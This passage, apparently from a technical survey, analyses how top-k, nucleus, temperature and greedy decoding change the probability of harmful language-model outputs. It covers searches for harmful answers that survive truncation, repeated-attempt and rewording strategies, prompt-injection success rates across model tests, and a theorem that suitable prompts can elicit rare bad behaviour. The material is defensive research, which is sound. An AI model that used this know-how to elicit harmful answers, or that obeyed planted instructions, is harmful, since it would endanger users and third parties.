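As noted earlier, top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If P(v) is the model's probability for token v, given the text so far, and m is the total probability of the tokens that the rule keeps, the new probabilities are

q(v) = P(v) / m for each token it keeps, and q(v) = 0 for every other token.

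When two tokens tie at the cutoff, software chooses between them by their order in the vocabulary, as Chen and Wang note in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026).

The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' q values. Truncation therefore excludes a text only if it cuts one of the text's tokens at the step where that token would come next. Exclusion does not depend on the text's total probability before truncation or on its meaning.

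### A small tree

Suppose again that a user asks an assistant for a stranger's home address, and that the model gives these probabilities:

| Text so far | Next token |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | Sorry 0.70, Well 0.22, Sure 0.08 |
| Well | no 0.80, (address) 0.15, maybe 0.05 |
| Sure | (address) 0.90, wait 0.10 |

In this tree, top-k sampling with k = 2 and nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keep the same tokens at every step the answer can reach. At the first step, "Sorry" and "Well" have a combined probability of 0.92, so both rules cut "Sure". Every answer that starts with "Sorry" is a refusal. After "Well", both rules keep "no" and the address and cut "maybe".

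| Answer | Plain sampling | k = 2 or p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorry … | 0.700 | 0.761 |
| Well, no | 0.176 | 0.201 |
| Well, (address) | 0.033 | 0.038 |
| Well, maybe | 0.011 | 0 |
| Sure, (address) | 0.072 | 0 |
| Sure, wait | 0.008 | 0 |

Under plain sampling, the direct harmful answer is more than twice as likely as the hesitant one. Truncation excludes the direct answer because "Sure" ranks third at the first step, but it keeps the hesitant answer because each of its tokens ranks second at its step. The probability of a harmful answer falls from 0.105 to 0.038.

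A small change in the settings reverses even this improvement. With p = 0.94, nucleus sampling keeps "Sure", and the harm probability is 0.107, slightly higher than under plain sampling.

### How many texts survive

Top-k sampling with k = 50 leaves 50^100, or about 10^170, of the roughly 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens. It excludes almost all texts of that length, but leaves far too many to check.

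Top-k and nucleus sampling exclude much of what people write. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran stories, news reports and Wikipedia articles through five open models and counted how often the writer's next token fell outside the allowed set.

| Setting | Human tokens cut |
|---|---|
| k = 10 | 18.1% |
| k = 50 | 8.1% |
| p = 0.9 | 8.0% |
| p = 0.95 | 3.9% |

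If these cuts were independent, sampling with k = 50 could produce only about 1.5% of 50-token passages. In practice the cuts can cluster, so the actual share may be quite different.

A rule that keeps a few dozen tokens at each step may well exclude the exact wording of a particular harmful document. A guarantee would require the rule to exclude every rewording of that document as well, since those are also harmful.

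A single unusual token doesn't always exclude a text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg et al., 2024) gives an example in which the target was 50 tokens from the model's training data. Every token in the target was the most likely one at its position except the 37th, which was the second most likely. Greedy decoding chose the most likely token there and went on to produce a different text, but top-k sampling with k = 40 produced the target 16.2% of the time.

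Software can easily check whether a rule excludes a given text. It runs the model over the text once and reads off each token's probability, without any sampling, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains. It has to check each token separately, because the product of the probabilities can round to zero even when the rule doesn't exclude the text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) multiplies 72 probabilities of 1/32,000, gets a result that rounds to zero, and concludes that some texts are impossible even under completely random sampling. That conclusion is wrong because, as explained earlier, the sampler never computes this product.

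### What rescaling does to the surviving texts

After cutting tokens, both rules divide the remaining probabilities by their sum, m, so that they add up to one, and so no token they keep becomes less likely. *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model* (Choi, Cho and Lee, 2022) treats this as a defining property of a class of rules that includes top-k, nucleus sampling and greedy decoding. A harmful text whose tokens are all kept is therefore at least as probable as under plain sampling.

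Each token that top-k or nucleus sampling keeps still has a probability of at least exp(−R)/V, the floor derived earlier. So unlimited use still makes harm certain if, for every prompt, at least one harmful answer below some fixed length remains possible.

With nucleus sampling, the total probability m of the kept tokens is at least p, so each step multiplies a surviving text's probability by at most 1/p. At p = 0.9, the maximum factor is about 1.11 per step and about 38,000 over 100 steps. At p = 0.95, the factor over 100 steps is at most about 170.

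The increase in a text's probability reaches its ceiling only if nucleus sampling keeps almost exactly p of the probability at every step. If one token has a probability of 0.99, the nucleus contains only that token, and its probability increases by a factor of 1.01. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 kept 92% of the probability on average. If it kept 92% at every step, the probability of a 100-token text would increase about 4,200-fold.

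Top-k sampling has no comparable limit on how much it can raise the probability of the tokens it keeps. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, keeping ten of them multiplies the probability of each by 100. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) points out that this factor can vary widely from step to step, and that a large k can include inappropriate tokens and raise their probability.

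Rescaling raises the probability of harmless texts too, so the total probability of harm may not rise even when one harmful text becomes much more likely. The total depends on which texts the rule removes. In the tree, k = 2 lowered the total by removing a likely harmful answer, while p = 0.94 raised it slightly by removing only a harmless one.

### Temperature and the order of operations

Temperature changes the tokens' probabilities but not their ranking. Top-k sampling therefore allows the same texts at every temperature above zero, although the probabilities of those texts change.

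Changing the temperature can change the nucleus, because it changes the tokens' probabilities. At a temperature of 1.5, the first tokens in the tree have probabilities of 0.59, 0.27 and 0.14. The first two add up to 0.86, so nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 also keeps the third, "Sure", and the direct harmful answer is possible again. At a temperature of 0.4, "Sorry" has a probability of 0.94, so it is the only token kept and the assistant always refuses.

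This happens only if the software applies the temperature first. According to Chen and Wang, the widely used library Transformers does so by default, while llama.cpp, which also runs open models, truncates first. If truncation comes first, the temperature doesn't affect which tokens are candidates, as *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* (2026) also notes. With p = 0.9 and a temperature of 1.5, the direct harmful answer in the tree is therefore possible in Transformers but not in llama.cpp.

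### What engineers wanted truncation to remove

*Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) drew each word of a story from the ten most probable, to avoid the unlikely words that spoil generated text. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling because no fixed k suits every step, as the number of sensible continuations varies from one to hundreds.

Hewitt and colleagues see truncation as an attempt to keep the words that could really come next and drop the rest. They show that nucleus sampling does this imprecisely. After "My name", the model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so a nucleus with p = 0.95 cuts every other word, including "was". After "The", the same threshold keeps more than ten thousand words. The rule can cut a word with a probability of nearly 0.05 in one place and keep a word with a probability below 0.0001 in another.

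*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a model's log-probabilities are never more than δ below the true ones, keeping only tokens with a probability above 1 − exp(−δ) excludes every token that cannot really come next. For example, if a model always gives each token at least 95% of its true probability, the tokens that can come next get at least 95% between them. That leaves at most 5% for all the impossible tokens, so keeping only tokens with a probability above 5% excludes them.

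That threshold can be impractically high. If a model sometimes gives a token only a tenth of its true probability, the threshold is 90%, and at many steps no token would pass. Top-k and nucleus sampling use much lower cutoffs, which change from step to step, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they remove every impossible token. Finlayson and colleagues also point out that any threshold discards some tokens that people do use.

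The main problem for safety is that truncation, even if it worked perfectly, would keep the tokens that people might write next, including those in harmful text. Finlayson and colleagues take the true distribution to be roughly that of text on the internet, where people post threats, scams and strangers' addresses.

### Searching for harmful answers that survive

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, looked for harmful answers that remain possible under top-k sampling with k = 10 and k = 20. They ran seven experiments, each with one harmful request and one of three open models, at temperatures from 0.2 to 1. Their program builds part of the tree of possible answers, prioritizing branches that seem likely to turn harmful, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. Unexplored branches can only add to this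 sum, so it is a proven lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, as long as one accepts the judge's decisions about which answers are harmful.

The tree search generated only 1,000 tokens for each setting. With the same number of tokens, direct sampling usually produced no harmful answers, so its Clopper–Pearson lower bound was zero. The tree search gave positive lower bounds in almost every case, ranging from 8 × 10^-40 to about 10^-6. In one experiment, it found a rare token that was consistently among the ten most probable, and the model gave a harmful answer after that token.

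The only two bounds of zero came from the same request to Phi-4 at a temperature of 0.2, one for each value of k. Some harmful answers were still possible in both cases. At a temperature of 0.4, this request had a bound of 4 × 10^-34 with k = 10, and temperature doesn't change which texts top-k allows, so the harmful answers found at 0.4 were also possible at 0.2. Halving a low temperature roughly squares the probability of an unlikely text, so these answers would have had a total probability of around 10^-67 at 0.2. The search either didn't reach them within its budget or rounded their probabilities to zero.

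By the same reasoning, if an output's probability has a positive lower bound with k = 10, no guarantee of zero probability can hold at any temperature above zero with k = 10 or larger, because a larger k keeps all the tokens that a smaller one does.

The size of the bounds is much less informative. For a request about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, direct sampling at a temperature of 1 with k = 20 gave harmful answers 10% of the time, but the proven bound was only 6 × 10^-16. In most of the experiments, the judge was also only a list of words. The list for one request about bank robbery includes "fire" and "tunnel", which could easily appear in a harmless answer.

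### The same model under different rules

Lin and colleagues formalized the search by asking whether, for a given model, prompt, decoding rule, judge and threshold τ, any single answer that the judge counts as harmful has a probability of at least τ.

A fixed threshold would make little sense, because longer answers are always less probable. They therefore set

τ(n) = ε × L(n)

where n is the length of the answer in tokens and L(n) is the average probability of the first n tokens of a sampled answer. In most tests ε was 10^-4, so a harmful answer counted if it was at least a ten-thousandth as probable as an average answer of its length.

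The formula sets the threshold at 1/10,000 of an average answer's probability. Lin and colleagues describe this as harm that may appear once in 10,000 answers, which is a different quantity. If an average 100-token answer has a probability of 10^-20, the threshold is 10^-24, and an answer at the threshold would almost never appear. The probability of harm could still be much higher, since it is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful answers.

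A single run is enough to settle the question for greedy decoding, but with sampling the number of possible answers grows too quickly with length to check them all. With k = 10, there are 10^20 paths of just 20 tokens. Lin and colleagues' program evaluated about 9,700 answers per prompt within its ten-minute limit, and at that speed 10^20 would take around 200 billion years. The program therefore skips paths below the threshold and searches the most promising ones first.

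They gave it 128 harmful requests. With Llama 3.1 8B's default nucleus sampling, it found a harmful answer above the threshold for 24% of them. With top-k sampling on the same model, the share rose above 90% for k = 5, 10 and 20. Thirty requests seemed safe under the default settings but unsafe under every alternative they tried.

If a model gives 96% of the probability to the first word of a refusal, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only that word, but top-k sampling with k = 5 keeps that word and four others. Under the default settings, Llama 3.1 8B had an average of only 2.3 candidates per step.

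These percentages give the share of requests for which a harmful answer exists, not how often the model gives one. They also depend on the threshold. Under the default settings, the share was 12.5% with ε = 1 and 31% with ε = 10^-8.

Failing to find a harmful answer is weak evidence of safety. Of the 128 requests to Llama 3.1 8B under its default settings, the program found a harmful answer for 31 and ran out of time on 89. It finished the other eight without finding one, but even for those it ruled out only answers above the threshold. The larger Llama 3.1 70B left fewer paths to search, and the program finished without finding a harmful answer for about 58 requests.

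Training can reduce the effect of the decoding rule. Lin and colleagues also tested a model that had undergone latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave safely despite disturbances to its internal activations. They found no harmful answers under the model's default settings, and harmful answers to only three of the 128 requests with k = 5.

### When truncation cuts the way out

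Truncation can also remove tokens that would have made an answer safer. Suppose a model has begun to give out private details, and at each of the next five steps it has an 8% chance of stopping. Under plain sampling, it has a 34% chance of stopping within those five steps. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only the token that continues, which has a 92% probability, so the model cannot stop at any of them.

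Top-k and nucleus sampling can also exclude the end-of-text token. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, prove this by constructing a model that always ranks the end token last but never gives it less than some fixed positive probability. The model's texts end with probability 1 under plain sampling, but they never end under any rule that always cuts at least the last-ranked token.

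As a simple repair, they propose keeping the end token at every step, whatever its rank. Choi and colleagues instead change the model so that the probability of ending after t tokens is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^t, for a fixed ε between 0 and 1. This bound approaches one as the text gets longer, so the end token eventually becomes the most probable, and neither top-k nor nucleus sampling can exclude it.

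Loops are a more common form of the problem. Language models tend to assign a phrase a higher probability each time they repeat it. Chen and Wang call a step "locked" if the sampler can only continue the loop. Plain sampling never locks a step in exact arithmetic, but nucleus sampling does once the loop's next token has a probability of at least p. A lower temperature can make locking easier. For example, if the software applies a temperature of 0.7 before truncating with p = 0.9, an original probability of 0.823 is enough.

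Chen and Wang gave eleven open models sentences and other short passages repeated up to 200 times, and calculated which tokens each sampler would allow next. With p = 0.9, 71% to 100% of the passages, depending on the model, were locked at every token in the last ten repetitions, while none were locked without truncation.

When the models wrote freely, truncation made less difference. Chen and Wang asked two of them for structured output, such as tables and lists, 360 times each. With the default settings, 59 of Qwen3-4B's answers and 54 of Llama-3.1-8B's looped until they reached the length limit. At the same temperature without truncation, 53 and 40 did. Most of these loops would therefore have reached the limit even without truncation, because the chance of escaping was already very small before truncation set it to zero.

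## Chance in sampling and hostile input as separate causes of failure

A system can cause harm because the sampler draws an unlikely harmful answer to an ordinary prompt, or because somebody sends a prompt to which a harmful answer is likely. Temperature and truncation change how the system answers a given prompt, but not which prompts it receives.

The harm probability h(x) measures the role of chance for one prompt x. What a hostile user can achieve with a single message depends on its highest value:

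h_max = max h(x), over all permitted prompts x

The rate of harm in ordinary use depends on the average:

h_avg = Σ D(x) h(x)

where D(x) is the share of the traffic that consists of prompt x. The average can't exceed the maximum, but it can be far below it. A developer who promises a bound for each use is making a claim about h_max, and one who promises a low average is making a claim about h_avg.

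### Two assistants with different weaknesses

Spike and Flat are two hypothetical assistants. Spike gives a harmful answer to one particular prompt 99.9% of the time. That prompt makes up a billionth of its traffic, and Spike's chance of giving a harmful answer to any other prompt is negligible. Flat has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to each prompt.

| | Spike | Flat |
|---|---|---|
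| h_avg | 10^-9 | 10^-6 |
| h_max | 0.999 | 10^-6 |
| Harmful answers per day, at 2.6 billion answers | 2.6 | 2,600 |
| Messages a hostile user needs for at least a 50% chance of harm | 1 | 690,000 |

Flat causes a thousand times as much harm as Spike in ordinary use. But a hostile user who knows Spike's bad prompt can almost always make Spike fail on the first try, while no choice of wording makes Flat more likely to fail.

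The two causes of failure also call for different remedies. Suppose that in both assistants the first token decides whether the answer is harmful, and that there are only two candidate tokens, one harmful and one harmless. In Flat, the harmful token's logit is 13.8 below the harmless one's. Halving the temperature doubles that gap and lowers the probability of harm from one in a million to one in a trillion. In Spike, the harmful token's logit is 6.9 above the harmless one's after the bad prompt, so halving the temperature raises the probability of harm from 99.9% to 99.9999%.

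Blocking the bad prompt, or training the model to refuse it, fixes Spike, but Flat has no bad prompt to block. Limiting how many messages each user can send does little to fix Spike but makes Flat very hard to exploit.

Ordinary testing also works much better on Flat than on Spike. A tester who samples 3 million answers to typical prompts has a 95% chance of seeing Flat fail at least once. The same test has only a 0.3% chance of including Spike's bad prompt, so testers have to search for it deliberately.

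Real models are vulnerable to both chance in sampling and hostile input. As described earlier, one request to Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million probability of producing a harmful output in its original wording, and a probability of 0.19 in its worst rewording.

### What greedy decoding removes

Greedy decoding removes the randomness from sampling. In exact arithmetic, each prompt has one answer, so h(x) is 0 or 1, and a single run shows which. The average h_avg becomes the share of traffic that gets a harmful answer. The maximum h_max is 1 if any permitted prompt has a harmful answer, and 0 otherwise.

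In the two-token version of the example, greedy decoding makes Flat completely safe, because a token with a probability of one in a million is never the more likely of the two. Spike becomes slightly worse, because its bad prompt now produces the unsafe output every time.

Greedy decoding can also turn a moderate risk into a certain one. If the harmful token has a probability of 51% after some prompt, sampling picks it about half the time, while greedy decoding always picks it. If the harmful token has 49% and another token has 51%, greedy decoding never picks it. A hostile user of a greedy system therefore only has to find a wording that makes the harmful token slightly more likely than any other, and that wording will then work for anyone who copies it. However, a failure that happens every time is easier for the developer to reproduce and fix.

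With greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling, all five models that Angell and colleagues tested gave a harmful answer to at least one plainly worded request.

With greedy decoding, a zero-probability guarantee requires a harmless answer to every permitted prompt. Checking one prompt is easy, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens, and real systems accept prompts thousands of times longer. At a billion checks a second, the 20-token prompts alone would take about 3 × 10^83 years. A tester can instead draw 3 million prompts from ordinary traffic. If none gets a harmful answer, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of one in a million on the share of ordinary prompts that get one, but this bound doesn't apply to a prompt that a hostile user has picked.

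### Why greedy answers still vary

On real hardware, the same prompt can get different answers even under greedy decoding because of rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) is 0, because representable numbers of that size are 8 apart and the 1 is rounded away. The order of addition can therefore affect the total, and a language model adds many numbers to compute each logit.

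To save time, servers process several users' prompts together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in an order that suits the size of the batch, so the order depends on who else is using the system. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that changing the order changes the last digits of the results, which is enough to change the top token when two tokens are nearly tied. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, with showing that the computation is often perfectly repeatable for a given batch. The results vary because the user's prompt lands in a different batch each time.

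*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example with Qwen3-8B, an open model. The model ran the same prompt alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed prompts. Four of the five answers were identical, but the one from the batch of 8 diverged at token 58. This shows that an answer can change with the batch, though one prompt isn't enough to measure how often that happens.

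In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much the disturbance changes token probabilities. They ran four open models on four kinds of chip, putting each test question in a batch with up to 15 randomly chosen others, and repeated this 50 times. At each step, they recorded the probabilities of the top ten tokens. For about 90% of these values, the highest and lowest of the 50 results differed by less than 0.01 percentage points. For about 1%, the gap reached 5 points.

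The large gaps occurred where a token's probability p was between about 0.1 and 0.9. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the softmax turns a small change δ in a token's logit into a change of roughly p(1 − p)δ in its probability. If δ is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 changes by about 0.025, and a probability of one in a million changes by about one in 10 million.

Rounding errors this small can directly change which token ranks first only when the top tokens are nearly tied. A harmful token that is nearly tied with a refusal may rank first in one batch and not in another, so h(x) for that prompt is neither 0 nor 1 in practice. A harmful token with a probability of one in a million has a logit about 13.8 below the top one, a gap too large for these errors to close.

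Rounding can lead to harmful output indirectly. In an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), it makes greedy decoding write "butter" instead of "eggs", and the rest of the text can then differ. A harmless switch early in an answer could lead to a passage in which a harmful token is clearly the most probable. Verifying a greedy system on ordinary hardware would require following both branches at every near tie, and a long answer may contain many.

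Numerical variation seems to affect long answers most. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With BF16, a 16-bit number format that many deployed systems use, the accuracy of one reasoning model, which writes long chains of thought, had a standard deviation of up to 9% on a set of competition maths problems. The variation almost vanished with 32-bit numbers, but Fu and colleagues point out that the model's weights then take up twice the memory. Engineers can also write software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch, and *Stochastic CHAOS* reports that this makes outputs identical to the last bit.

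A developer can therefore pay for repeatable greedy decoding. One run is then enough to verify the model's answer to a given prompt, but each prompt must be checked separately.

### Tokens that greedy decoding can never choose

In one unusual case, greedy decoding excludes a token for every prompt. Suppose the two lists of numbers behind each logit, one for the token and one for the text so far, have only one entry each. If three tokens have the numbers 3, 1 and −2, and the text's number is s, the logits are 3s, s and −2s. The token with 3 has the highest logit when s is positive, and the token with −2 has the highest when s is negative. All three tie when s is zero, so the token with 1 never has the highest logit on its own.

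The same thing can happen with longer lists. If a token's list is a weighted average of other tokens' lists, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits, and an average can't be higher than the highest value in it. (Some models also add a constant to each token's logit, which complicates the test.)

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 public models for tokens that could never be ranked first. For each token, they ran a fast search for a list of numbers, representing the text, that would rank the token first. If that failed, they used a slower, exact method that either found such a list or proved that none existed. Only 13 models, all for translation, had any of these tokens, which were mostly rare and noisy vocabulary entries. The seven language models had none.

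The result is instructive but has little practical use for safety. The proof requires no search through prompts, because it concerns only the token's own list and those of its neighbours. However, the guarantee fails once the system samples. In the example, the token that can never rank first has a probability of about a third when s is close to zero.

### A hostile user who tries again

Hostile users can also exploit chance by finding a prompt with a moderate harm probability and sending it repeatedly. If the answers are independent, a prompt with a harm probability of 1% has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Under greedy decoding, resending the same prompt helps only if batch effects change the output. Otherwise, the user has to change the wording.

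Under sampling, a user can both try different wordings and send the same wording again. Suppose one of 25 wordings produces harmful output 19% of the time, the rest almost never do, and the user doesn't know which one it is. Sending each wording once produces harmful output 19% of the time, and sending each twice does so at least once 34% of the time. After the first success, the user knows which wording to repeat.

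The company that runs the system can limit repeated attempts by banning accounts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account banned, the user succeeds before the ban only about 17% of the time. With unlimited attempts, the user would be certain to succeed eventually. Users can weaken this protection by opening new accounts.

An attacker can try the same attack many times by aiming it at many people's AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending messages or running programs. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or file that an agent reads while working for somebody else. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes reaches every agent that summarises it. If a thousand agents read the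 email and each has a 1% chance of obeying, about ten will obey.

### Success rates after many attempts

For this reason, developers and testers now report how often an attack succeeds within a given number of attempts, usually 1, 10 and 100. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in tests by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100.

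If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time and 100 attempts 99% of the time. The measured rates are lower, so the chance must differ from case to case. They fit well with a simple model in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance in 63% of cases and no chance in the other 37%. That model predicts success rates of 34% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. Other mixtures would also fit, and the resistant cases may have a very low chance rather than none.

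Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar pattern in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through the screen, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the rate for 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results from April 2026, gives a success rate for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, of 0.1% after one attempt and still near zero after 100.

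Anthropic's card from September uses 1, 10 and 15 attempts. Gray Swan tested the models with 1,804 known attacks in 37 scenarios.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The figures for Fable 5.1 are based on five successes in 7,124 runs, which gives a 95% range of about 0.02% to 0.16% for a single attempt.

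All of these rates depend on the attacks in the test. A few weeks earlier, Opus 5 had scored 2.0% after 15 attempts on the same benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. For the September card, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, and the figure rose to 4.8%. Other changes to the set-up may explain part of the increase.

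A second test in the card comes closer to separating the two causes. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The firm then trained a stronger version, for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. The table gives the share of successful attempts, with the number of scenarios with at least one success in brackets. The models reasoned before answering, and the safeguards specific to prompt injection were off.

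| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) |

Sonnet 5 gives the clearest comparison. A separate safeguard sent many of the other two models' requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but it sent none of Sonnet 5's in the earlier test. Sonnet 5's success rate rose 65-fold because the inputs changed. Chance in sampling could not plausibly produce a rise that large over 8,000 attempts.

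Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, since Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used to score it. Real attackers usually don't know their target so well, and making many attempts increases their risk of detection. The 90.93% figure is therefore far too high as an estimate of risk in ordinary use, but it is more useful as evidence about h_max, because a maximum has to include the best-informed attacker.

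In the same test, Anthropic switched on classifiers that look for planted instructions in what the agent reads. This cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 91% to 18% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. With an 18% chance on each attempt, at least one success in 200 attempts is almost certain.

In the stronger test of Fable 5.1, every successful attack went through the older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the success rate for those requests at about 0.1%, but only for this attacker's inputs and the kinds of request that the safeguard let through. Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the new model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on all its prompt injection tests.

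Multi-attempt rates still mix the two causes, because an attempt may be a new input, a new draw from the sampler, or both. Testers could separate the causes by sending each input many times to estimate h(x) for that input. The highest estimate would be a lower bound on h_max, though only a rough one because each estimate is noisy.

### Whether prompt injection can be fully prevented

According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar warning about solutions within the model itself. Its reason, according to the website Superalign, is that current designs can't reliably separate data from instructions. The PYMNTS article *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% attack success rate as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem".

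The British agency's reason concerns inputs. A model receives its user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens, and it has to infer from the content which parts are instructions. A greedy model has the same difficulty, and if it wrongly treats a planted sentence as an instruction, it will do so every time it receives the same text. Anthropic's reason for distrusting fixed tests also concerns inputs, since a model may do well against known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones.

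These warnings lead to a conclusion much like that of the positive-probability argument, but they don't depend on the softmax and would hold even if every model used greedy decoding. They are also more worrying in practice, because an attacker who finds the right input can make a harmful action likely, while the softmax guarantees only that its probability is above zero, perhaps 10^-900.

In recent tests, Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, and Fable 5.1, with all safeguards on, resisted every attack in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. If those 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.3%. But attempts in the same scenario probably tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the test would amount to 110 trials and the bound would be nearly 3%. The attacks also came from tests against an older model, Opus 4.7, so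 they were not tailored to Fable 5.1.

Microsoft has tried a different approach with FIDES, which PYMNTS describes as a way to prevent such attacks deterministically. It uses information flow control, an older computer security technique in which software tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts what untrusted data can influence. The agent may still mistake a planted sentence for an order, but a fixed rule outside the model decides whether the resulting action can go ahead.

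## What has been proved about eliciting rare behaviour with prompts

The softmax guarantees that the harm probability h(x) is above zero for every prompt x, but a hostile user needs a prompt for which it is high. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove a theorem that applies only to models of a certain form. If such a model has any positive probability of showing a behaviour, some prompt can trigger it, and longer prompts can make it more likely. For these models, even a probability of 10^-900 would be no protection, because the right prompt could raise it almost to one.

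### The theorem

Wolf and colleagues treat a model as a source of sentences. A judge gives each sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and they measure the model's behaviour after a prompt by the average score of its next sentence. If the judge gives every harmful sentence −1 and every other sentence +1, the average is 1 − 2h, where h is the probability that the next sentence is harmful. An average of −0.8 then means that this probability is 90%.

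The main premise is that the model's probability for any sequence of sentences s is a mixture of two parts:

P(s) = α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s)

P₋ is a badly behaved source of text, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. It is as if one of the two sources were chosen at random before the first sentence, P₋ with probability α, and all the text then came from that source.

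The theorem needs two more conditions:

- The parts stay distinguishable. However much text the bad part has written, the KL divergence between the two parts' predictions for the next sentence is more than β on average. (This β is unrelated to the penalty strength in the earlier section on training.)
- The bad part stays bad. After every prompt, its average score is at most γ, a negative number.

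Then for any ε above zero, there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε. With natural logarithms, a sufficient length in sentences is

(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β

The proof is a case of Bayesian updating. Someone who didn't know which author had written a text would revise their guess with each sentence, and the mixture's weights change in the same way. After a prompt s,

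odds of the bad part = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

The argument has four steps:

1. If the bad part writes k sentences, the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) is more than βk on average, because each sentence adds more than β.
2. At least one sequence of k sentences must reach that average. Take it as the prompt.
3. After this prompt, the whole model's average score differs from the bad part's by at most 2 × (1 − α)/α × P₊(s)/P₋(s).
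4. If P₊(s)/P₋(s) is below αε/4, this difference is less than ε. The formula gives the number of sentences that this takes.

Suppose α is one in a million and β is 5, and each sentence of the prompt is exactly e^5 (about 148) times as probable under the bad part as under the good part.

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the bad part |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.015% |
| 2 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 77% |
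| 4 | 99.8% |

With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 3.5, so four sentences are enough.

For the LLaMA models they studied, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log 1/α is between 18 and 30, which puts α between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. They estimate that β is between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, a prompt of about 1 to 7 sentences is then enough. The required length grows slowly as α shrinks, because it depends on the logarithm of α. Even with α = 10^-900 and β = 5, about 415 sentences would be enough, and many current systems accept prompts of that length.

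### System prompts, conversations and repeated sampling

Developers often put fixed instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. If the instructions resemble text from the good part, they count as evidence for it, and the user has to outweigh them. Under some further conditions, a system prompt of m sentences adds this much to the sufficient length:

(β′/β) m + (σ/β) √(m/δ) + 1

Here β′ is an upper limit on the average evidence for the good part in each sentence, σ measures how much the evidence varies, and δ is the chance that the result fails. Wolf and colleagues estimate β = 20, β′ = 30 and σ² = 50 for one behaviour. With these values and δ = 0.1, a system prompt of ten sentences adds about 20 sentences. (The rest of the formula is as before. The published theorem has log 1/δ where its proof uses log 1/ε.)

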